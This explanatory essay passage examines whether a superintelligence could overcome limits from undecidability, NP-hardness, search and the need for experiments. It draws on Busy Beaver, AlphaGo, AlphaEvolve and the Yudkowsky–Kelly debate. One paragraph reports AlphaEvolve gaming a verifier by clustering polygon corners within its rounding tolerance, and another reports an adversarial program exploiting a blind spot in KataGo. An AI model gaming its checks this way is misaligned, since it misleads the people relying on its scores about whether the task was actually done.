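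The Busy Beaver problem is about Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that move along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s according to a table of instructions. Some eventually stop and others run forever. The nth Busy Beaver value, S(n), is the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states, starting on a blank tape, can take before stopping. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

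A five-state machine's table has ten entries with 21 possibilities each, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables. The collaborators began with empty tables and filled in an entry only when a running machine needed it. If the first instruction sends the machine to the right forever, the other nine entries never matter, so one case covers 21⁹ tables. This method and a rule against counting renamed copies left 181,385,789 machines.

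For each of these, the collaborators had to prove either that it stops or that it never does. Running a machine can show that it stops. To show that it doesn't, they usually looked for a set of conditions that the machine can never leave and that contains no stopping point. Programs using such methods settled all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take about 10³⁵ years at a billion steps a second.

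The 45 minutes is only the time a computer needs to check the finished proof. Hundreds of people spent two years finding the methods, building on decades of earlier work. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

The triples problem has by far the largest search space in the table, yet it took much less computing than checkers because each test could eliminate more candidates. All three problems also have exact rules, so a computer could rule out candidates with certainty.

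### Questions no single method can answer

The best-known problem that no procedure can solve in general is the halting problem, which is determining whether a given program will eventually stop. If a procedure could always do this correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "stops". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so no such procedure can exist, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

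It follows that no procedure can compute S(n) for every n. Anyone who knew S(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps to decide whether it ever stops, since one still running after that never will. People can prove particular values, as they did for S(5), but each new one may need new ideas.

The difficulty grows quickly with the next value, S(6). After the same kind of reduction, there are about 33 billion six-state machines. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the same collaboration, reports that 608 were still undecided at the end of October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The longest-running machine known to stop does so after a number of steps that people can describe only as a tower of powers of ten whose height is itself too large to write out. Nobody could run this machine step by step, but people know it stops because they found rules that let them skip most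 of its steps.

One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly calculates a new number from the last. It multiplies an even number by 3/2. It multiplies an odd number by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops only if at some point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of this at less than one in 10²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, but nobody has proved whether the machine stops. If it never does, running it for longer can't prove that.

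Larger machines can encode almost any famous problem in mathematics. A 25-state machine stops only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. A 748-state machine can search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. Kurt Gödel proved that these axioms, if consistent, cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the search will fail and cannot establish the value of S(748). bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reported a 493-state machine that puts the same limit on an even stronger set of axioms.

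Better thinking can still settle individual cases. In March 2026, bbchallenge reported that Jason Yuen had used Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to prove that the last 140 undecided programs in a related problem never stop. The result was tentative. AI systems have also helped with many of the recent six-state cases.

Undecidability is also less of an obstacle in practice, because most practical questions come with a limit. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but running a program for an hour shows whether it stops within an hour. Gödel made the same point in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Aaronson describes. No procedure can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, but a computer can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string up to that length. The obstacle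 is then combinatorial explosion again. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, and with n = 1,000 the stars would burn out long before the computer finished.

### Trying every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that solves any problem whose answers can be checked quickly, provided some program can solve it. The method runs every possible program at once. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total running time, so each extra bit halves its share. The method checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one.

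If a program of l bits can find the answer in t steps, Levin's method takes about 2ˡ × t steps to run that program to completion. The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the problem. If we ignore constant factors, as theorists often do, no other method can be faster, including any that a superintelligence might invent.

But the constant is enormous. A program as long as 40 characters of ordinary text has 320 bits, and 2³²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, more than the 10⁹³ bits that Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could process. Useful programs are usually much longer.

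The size of the constant depends on the programming language. If a solver has already found a useful routine and can refer to it by a short name, programs that use it become shorter, and every bit saved halves the time. Solomonoff built his later designs for learning machines on this idea. So knowledge can make up for a lack of speed, but the solver must first acquire it.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

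Levin's method has a list of programs to try, but Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that the possibilities of an evolving world can't be listed in advance. Kauffman often uses the example of a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, hold a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses depend on what else is around and what somebody wants, and no rule generates all of them.

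New uses arise in evolution in much the same way. The swim bladder, which fish use to control their depth, developed from the lungs of earlier fish. Nobody could have deduced the swim bladder from what lungs did at the time, and once it existed, it gave worms and bacteria a new place to live. If new things keep creating new possibilities, there is no fixed set of possibilities to search exhaustively. Heylighen similarly describes the possible sequences of events in the real world as "effectively *unbounded*".

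A simple reply is that any plan people can write down is a string of characters, and there are only finitely many strings below a given length. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of 10,000 characters, or about five pages. A short program could print them all, given enough time. They would include instructions for spearing a fish with a screwdriver, and a description of the swim bladder that could in principle have been read before fish existed. Heylighen himself counts 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers that a language model could give in 500 words, and these also form a finite list. Longer plans only require a higher limit, and even a skill that people can't put into words could be listed as the finite string of signals sent to a robot's motors.

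Defenders of the argument can answer that a list of strings is not a list of possibilities, since a text from 1850 that happened to explain how to set up a website would have meant nothing to its readers. That is true, but candidates are still easy to generate. The difficulty is telling which of them would work. Gödel could propose checking every short proof because a fixed set of rules is enough to determine whether a proof is valid. There are no such rules for plans, because a plan's success depends on facts the planner may not know and on things other people have yet to invent.

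Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also conclude that organisms can discover new uses for things in a way that algorithms cannot. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because people don't list every use of a screwdriver either. They notice one that suits the job and try it. A machine with good enough judgement about what to try could do the same, but it would still have to find out whether the idea worked. A program could print a successful plan for eradicating malaria on its first day, but nobody could tell it apart from the many others that only sounded convincing.

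## Does a capable problem-solver need exhaustive search?

Exhaustive search fails on large problems, and some critics of superintelligence argue that no solver, however clever, could always find a shortcut. They rely on complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, and they believe that no fast method exists for many important problems.

### What makes a problem NP-hard

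P is the class of problems that have an efficient method, in the sense explained in the last section. One example is deciding whether two numbers share a factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that Euclid's method for this takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the numbers. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked efficiently, even if finding one is hard. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes a few minutes, though solving it may take all evening.

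Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. If they were, any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently could also be solved efficiently. Aaronson compares this to a world in which anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Almost all complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. One example is satisfiability, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets every one of a set of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". Large Sudokus and jigsaw puzzles are also NP-complete. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. NP-hard problems are at least this hard, but may have no quick way to check an answer. Deciding whether the salesman has a tour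 under 1,000 kilometres is NP-complete, while finding his shortest tour is NP-hard.

### The argument from hardness

Keith Adams, who worked on AI at Facebook, gives a recent version of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He writes that hard problems limit any intelligence, and that "the intractability results don't care how smart they are". His examples are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit.

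Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, applied a similar idea to machines that design better machines. He supposed that designing intelligence is an N² problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design. If a team with an intelligence of 1 does 4 units of work to build an AI with an intelligence of 2, that AI can do 8 units in the same time. This is enough to build a mind with an intelligence of √8, or 2.83, about 40 per cent more than its own. That mind can do 11.3 units and build one with an intelligence of 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent. In general, a mind of intelligence N builds one of intelligence 2√N, so the gains keep shrinking and the designs approach a limit of 4, twice the intelligence of the first AI.

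This ceiling exists only because each designer starts from nothing. Engineers normally keep the old design and improve it. If going from N to M takes only M² − N² units of work, the same calculation gives intelligences of 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on, rising by a little under 2 each time without limit. That is steady growth, so Naam could still be right that there will be no sudden take-off. His example of Intel also fits the ceiling badly. Its engineers used each generation of processors to design the next, and he notes that performance doubled at roughly constant intervals, which is exponential growth.

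The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that human-level AI would soon lead to something better if people built it by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott claimed in *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012) that no such methods exist unless P = NP. But he required an extendible method to produce programs that efficiently solve every problem, up to a growing size, in some NP-complete class. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that an intelligence explosion needs only programs that vastly outperform people. They agreed that P and NP probably differ, and Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted their rebuttal.

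McDermott also objected, in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, that an endless series of improvements reaches a limit if each is much smaller than the one before. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his argument specified a minimum size for each improvement, and that more intelligent systems would invent new methods instead of extending one method forever. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that minds far beyond the human level are possible.

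### Typical cases and near-best answers

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, disputes nearly every step of the hardness argument. The argument is that most important tasks are NP-hard, so even the best solver can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals and gains only slightly larger rewards, which never add up to much. Gwern's main reply is that NP-hardness concerns methods that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst one, while people usually need only a good answer to the particular case they face.

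The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, can be solved without checking every tour, even for some very large sets. Specialists have found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 cities, although the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. They also have a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that they knew by 2007 to be at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, or 474 metres in every 1,000 kilometres.

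They can know this without knowing the best tour because they can calculate a length that no tour can beat. Every tour uses two roads at each town, and each road joins two towns. Adding up the lengths of the two shortest roads from every town and halving the total therefore gives a lower bound. Better bounds take more mathematics but work in the same way. If a tour is only slightly longer than the bound, it can be only slightly longer than the best tour. The program can also discard any part of the search space whose bound is above the length of a tour already found.

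Satisfiability programs do similarly well on many practical cases. Gwern quotes a report on a planning problem with 19.89 million true-or-false variables and 69.99 million conditions. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits, but the search took only 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation into satisfiability, and the program never had to undo a choice.

Naam's example of protein folding has a similar history. Finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in simplified models, yet real proteins fold themselves, often in well under a second, so they can't be worst cases. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. It did this by learning from roughly 170,000 structures that people had already worked out, mostly by experiment, rather than by simulating every atom or searching through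 every fold.

Walsh anticipated part of this reply. He granted that heuristics often solve problems that are intractable in the worst case, but said that heuristics have limits too, and that some problems will be too hard even for a superhuman mind that settles for approximate answers. Theorists have proved that some problems are hard even to approximate. Suppose each condition in a satisfiability problem names three variables and fails for only one of their eight combinations of values. Setting each variable to true or false by coin toss then satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably higher fraction, even when some assignment satisfies every condition. This result, too, limits only what a method can guarantee for every possible case.

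Some problems are hard in typical cases because people designed them to be. At a trillion guesses a second, finding the key to a modern 128-bit cipher would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average, and if the cipher is well made, a nearly correct guess looks no different from any other wrong one. The hardness argument is strong here, but Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency seldom needs to break the mathematics, because it can steal keys, tap cables or plant flaws in software. He calls this changing the problem. A warehouse company does something similar when it sticks barcodes to the floor so that its robots don't have to recognise their surroundings.

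Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh that a superintelligence does not have to solve undecidable problems, and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. He also suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits. That is too hopeful, because the best general quantum method reduces a search of N candidates only to about √N steps, so searching 2ⁿ candidates would still take about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. He is too pessimistic when he quotes his own earlier claim that better solutions to such problems will come only from more hardware. But Robert Bixby, who developed leading optimisation software, estimated that between 1991 and 2007 better methods alone made programs for one large family of NP-hard problems about 29,000 times faster.

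### What a small advantage is worth

More computing power may still bring diminishing returns. Thorstad's point that exponential growth in computing produces linear gains comes from Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022). According to *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, an online summary of Thorstad's article, they found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling. Over 50 years, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

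However, the size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400 points of lead in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, which gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in one game. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Likewise, a shipping company that cut its costs by 1 or 2 per cent could gain a great deal on rivals whose profit margins were only a few per cent.

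These examples are competitions, where being slightly better than the others is enough. Curing a disease is different, because a drug programme that is 2 per cent better may still cure nobody. Gwern shows that the hardness argument does not rule out a powerful AI. He concludes only that establishing limits on what an AI can do would require a much more detailed analysis, and that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

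### Why some shortcuts work

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. This seems to make all heuristics useless, because on that average a brilliant solver does no better than one that picks at random.

Suppose there are eight candidates and each is either good or bad, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible problems. A solver tests three candidates. Whatever it finds, 32 of the 256 problems fit the results, and each untested candidate is good in 16 of those 32. The three tests therefore give the solver no information about the other five candidates. Newell and Simon described this case, in which solutions are scattered at random.

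The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of them have essentially no pattern. If we write a problem's scores as a string of bits, fewer than one in 500,000 such strings can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Real-world problems usually arise from things like geography, chemistry or human habits, which give them patterns a solver can use.

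Hill-climbing works on the salesman's route because similar tours have similar lengths. When he reverses a stretch of a 60-town tour, he replaces only two roads and keeps the other 58, so the new tour is nearly as good as the old one or slightly better. Good tours therefore tend to resemble other good tours. If each tour's score were random, they wouldn't, and improving a tour step by step would be pointless.

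The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem. A solver that does well where nearby candidates have similar scores must do badly on some problems where they don't. This would limit a superintelligence only if it regularly met such problems, like guessing the key to a good cipher.

### Deciding what to ignore

In all these examples, somebody had already reduced the problem to towns and distances, or to variables and conditions. Working out what belongs in the problem can be harder than solving it. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, while trying to describe actions in formal logic. They found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, they would have to state that painting a box does not move it. With 100 facts and 50 actions, there could be 5,000 such statements.

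Logicians have largely solved this narrow version with a general rule that a fact stays as it was unless some listed cause changes it. Philosophers took up the wider question of how a mind can tell what is relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about robots that must fetch a spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot knows that the bomb is on the same wagon as the battery, but it pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. The second robot is designed to work out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room, ruling out thousands of irrelevant consequences one by one.

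The third robot fails because it tries to deduce the relevance of every item separately. Training instead adjusts a learned system so that some features of a situation strongly affect its output and most have almost no effect. The system never has to list the features it disregards. Similarly, a person who has seen a few explosions looks at the wagon before the wallpaper. This makes the work manageable, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will disregard the right things.

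*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows how learned judgements of relevance can go wrong. The researchers added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Some language models of the time subtracted the five small kiwis from the total, and accuracy fell by as much as 65 per cent. Newer models are much stronger, but any problem-solver that relies on such judgements runs some risk of this kind of mistake.

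### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

Game programs give the clearest record of learned judgement replacing search. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion chess positions in a three-minute move. Go has far more possible sequences of play than chess, roughly 10³⁶⁰, because players have about 250 options a turn and games last about 150 turns. Yet *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo beat the European champion while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

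AlphaGo used one trained network to estimate which moves a strong player would consider and another to estimate who was winning, so it didn't need to play every line to the end. Looking ten moves ahead with 250 options each time gives about 10²⁴ sequences. If a network can safely reduce the 250 options to five, there are about ten million. The same approach worked in chess. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a conventional program that examined about 60 million.

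Part of the search took place during training. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulated lines of play for each move. At around 200 moves a game, that makes about 1.6 trillion simulations, far more than any person could play through but a negligible share of 10³⁶⁰. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) describes a network that chose moves without searching ahead at all and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It had learned from ten million games whose positions Stockfish had scored, so another program had done the searching beforehand.

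Heuristics can also have serious gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program was poor at ordinary Go, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, mainly because KataGo misjudged stones arranged in a loop. A strong amateur learned to win the same way. An exhaustive search could not make this mistake, but nobody can run one, and KataGo still beats every human who doesn't know about the weakness.

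### Many tries and a reliable check

A system with fairly good judgement can improve its results by trying many times, provided it can recognise success. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

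If each independent attempt has a probability p of one in a thousand of succeeding, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time, and 5,000 attempts 99.3 per cent of the time. Reaching even odds takes about 0.7/p attempts. A solver that picks chess sequences at random would need something like 10⁸⁸ attempts to hit a particular one, but training can improve its judgement and raise p enough that thousands of attempts are likely to succeed.

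The formula also assumes that the solver can tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose its verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the solver stops at the first answer accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is one in a thousand and f is 1 per cent, an accepted answer has only a 9 per cent chance of being correct. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more reliable. The table shows the chance of ending up with a correct answer.

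| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Accepts 1 in 10,000 wrong answers | Accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 91% | 9.1% |

A useful verifier must accept wrong answers much less often than the solver produces right ones, so harder problems need better verifiers. Rejecting correct answers does less damage, because a verifier that rejects half of them only doubles the number of attempts needed.

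Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated attempts help a language model solve problems in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave the model real software bugs to fix and checked its repairs with automatic tests. It fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. On mathematics problems without an automatic verifier, they chose the most common answer. Accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though correct answers kept appearing among the samples.

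### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines learned judgement, a verifier and repetition (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person writes a simple program as a starting solution and another program to score any proposed solution. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some earlier solutions and their scores, and the model suggests changes. The scoring program runs each new version, and the system stores the promising ones, keeping some variety so that it does not get stuck on one approach. It repeats this process, often thousands of times.

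This resembles Bremermann's early experiments with evolution, but instead of random changes, a language model trained on a great deal of code and mathematics proposes changes that have a reasonable chance of working. AlphaEvolve used this approach to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

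In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. Instead of asking for a solution directly, they often asked it to write a program that searches for one. Calling a language model is slow, but a single call could produce a program that quickly tested millions of candidates. Brute-force search was still useful, but the language model chose where to apply it.

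They also saw AlphaEvolve exploit a flaw in a verifier. The task was to find a polygon in which each corner is equally far from four others. The verifier allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same spot, where the distances between them were too small to tell apart. The calculation above assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. A system that searches for high scores will tend to find these mistakes, so the rate of false acceptances can be far higher than random testing suggests.

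The team chose problems that a computer could score, so their results are weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve would do on mathematics in general. It did less well on some questions about prime numbers, where it failed to use the structure of the problem even after experts gave it hints. Finding a better example also doesn't prove that it is the best possible. For a few problems, the team passed AlphaEvolve's constructions to other AI systems, which wrote proofs and translated them into a form that a computer could check.

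### Open mathematics in 2026

AI systems have since begun to solve open problems whose answers are proofs. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from the research institute Epoch AI (2026), reports a test on 68 of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems solved two (3 per cent) on a fixed budget and five (7 per cent) across all the attempts reported. Even two is a striking result for problems that nobody had solved before, but the extra attempts still left 63 unsolved.

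The other 63 problems might be solved with more attempts or might be beyond these systems, and we can't tell which from failures alone. If 1,000 independent attempts at a problem fail, we can be 95 per cent confident only that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 0.3 per cent. If p is 0.2 per cent, another few thousand attempts would probably produce a solution, but p might also be so small that no feasible number of attempts would be enough.

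On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mistakes in the reasoning of these proofs are very unlikely, though somebody still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, an article in The Next Web, the collection includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special family of shapes, and that proof did not follow the standard procedure.

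Mathematicians have had only a day to read the manuscripts, so 722 is a count of manuscripts, not established theorems. It also doesn't show how many attempts failed. Even so, the collection suggests that producing candidate proofs is no longer the main difficulty in some parts of mathematics. Reading 722 papers carefully takes people a long time, and the ones with Lean proofs are useful sooner because a computer has already done most of the checking.

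### When nobody can write the test

Research usually has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), AI agents worked on unpublished research questions from two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

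The difference between the engineering and the research fits the earlier calculation. An agent can run its code, see an error message and try again, so it has a fairly good verifier for the engineering. No program can check whether an experiment answers the question, or whether the question was worth asking in that form, so the agent has to rely on its own judgement. If it accepts weak work too easily, more attempts will produce more weak work.

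Two case studies can show that current agents may complete the engineering and still fail at the research, but not how often this happens. If agents succeeded on half of all such questions, they would fail on both a quarter of the time, and even with a success rate of 70 per cent they would do so 9 per cent of the time. The judges knew the questions better than anyone, but they had already answered them in their own way and may have been hard to please. A later study could use more questions and independent judges who didn't know which papers came from machines.

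Such a study would take a lot of work, because experts would have to read every paper. Developers would have the same problem if they tried to get better research from the agents by running them repeatedly. A thousand runs would produce a thousand papers, and without a reliable test, someone would have to read them to find out whether any were good.

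## Can faster thinking replace experiments?

Testing a new cancer drug takes longer than checking a proof by computer, even if everyone agrees on the test. Kevin Kelly based his criticism of thinkism on such slow tests. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he supposed that the first smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". Some enthusiasts expected such a machine to solve protein folding in a few hours and email orders to laboratories that make proteins. They expected a courier to deliver the parts of a device that could build more advanced devices two days later. Kelly thought they were confusing intelligence with work.

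He argued that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Getting that data requires experiments on living things, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

A superintelligence could try to get around this by simulating the cell. Kelly argued in 2017 that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Somebody also has to compare the model with real cells, which means waiting for those cells to change. Leaving things out is often harmless, and engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand without following every atom in the steel. But they know what to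 ignore because people have been testing steel for a long time, and nobody knows ageing cells that well.

Kelly argued against the idea of instant progress, but he expected AI to speed up discovery significantly. He also admitted that he could be wrong about superintelligence.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A few months before Kelly's post, Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people badly underestimate how much a mind can learn from a little data. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, in a binary code. The signal stops after about seven weeks and four million bits, and the next instalment arrives ten years later.

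Scientists work out that each instalment is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture and test the students' theories on the other 224. They have to revise their physics after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders are slow-witted aliens, and people eventually outmanoeuvre them over a period that lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

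Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepted that it could learn only so much from data, because each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 ideal bits could pick out one theory from about a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

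In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the number of bits in a video greatly overstates what anyone could learn from it. Two frames of a falling apple might be enough to work out that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object, and three might reveal that it is accelerating. Later frames are nearly all alike, so frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

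In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but nobody could see this in a video of two apples. If the apples weighed 100 grams each and were half a metre apart, each would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (The essay gives a distance about ten times smaller because its calculation doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

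The video fits many other theories. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by the attraction between masses, a viewer would have to suppose that something off-screen is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Titotal also invited readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

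However, titotal attacked a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Titotal took him to mean that the AI would consider Newton's theory very probable after three frames of the apple, and Einstein's fairly likely after one frame each of an apple and a blade of grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would think of Einstein's theory. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that the equation for general relativity is short, so a superintelligence might find it about as simple as Newton's. That could well be true, but the AI would still not know which theory was right.

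Even the people in Yudkowsky's story don't get far by thought alone. They learn a lot from physics papers that report the aliens' experiments. To build anything in the aliens' world, they have to send orders to laboratories there and trick somebody into mixing what the laboratories make.

### When several theories fit

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains it with a shopping trip. If you spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each, I know that you didn't buy six oranges. You might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and I can't find out which by thinking harder about the ten dollars, but I could by looking in the bag.

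Probability theory gives an exact version of this. For two theories A and B and some data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the data, and the last fraction is the odds beforehand. The middle fraction is the probability of the data under A divided by its probability under B. If both theories predict a webcam frame equally well, that fraction is 1. After 2,000 such frames, the odds have been multiplied by 1²⁰⁰⁰, or 1, so they are unchanged.

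Better thinking can help with other parts of the formula. A clever mind might notice that theory A is simpler than B, or that B contradicts itself, and change the starting odds. It might also think of an observation for which the theories make different predictions. Einstein calculated that light grazing the Sun should bend by about a two-thousandth of a degree, twice as much as Newton's theory suggested. Astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test this.

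Good reasoning can also lead to the wrong answer. A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers used the same reasoning to propose a planet called Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Astronomers could not have told the two cases apart without observations.

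But Mercury is also a good example for the optimists. Astronomers had the data by 1859, when Le Verrier reported the discrepancy, but nobody had the idea that explained it until Einstein in 1915. Amodei gives a more recent case. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A mind that had read everything might find many more results like these, and would need experiments only to confirm them.

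### Getting more out of each experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but argues that they don't have to be as slow as they are now. Researchers can run them faster, run many at once, use less material, or choose more informative ones. One robotic system runs 1,536 chemical tests at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. Instead of dropping weights from a tower, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, and repeat this thousands of times in the time it takes to climb the tower.

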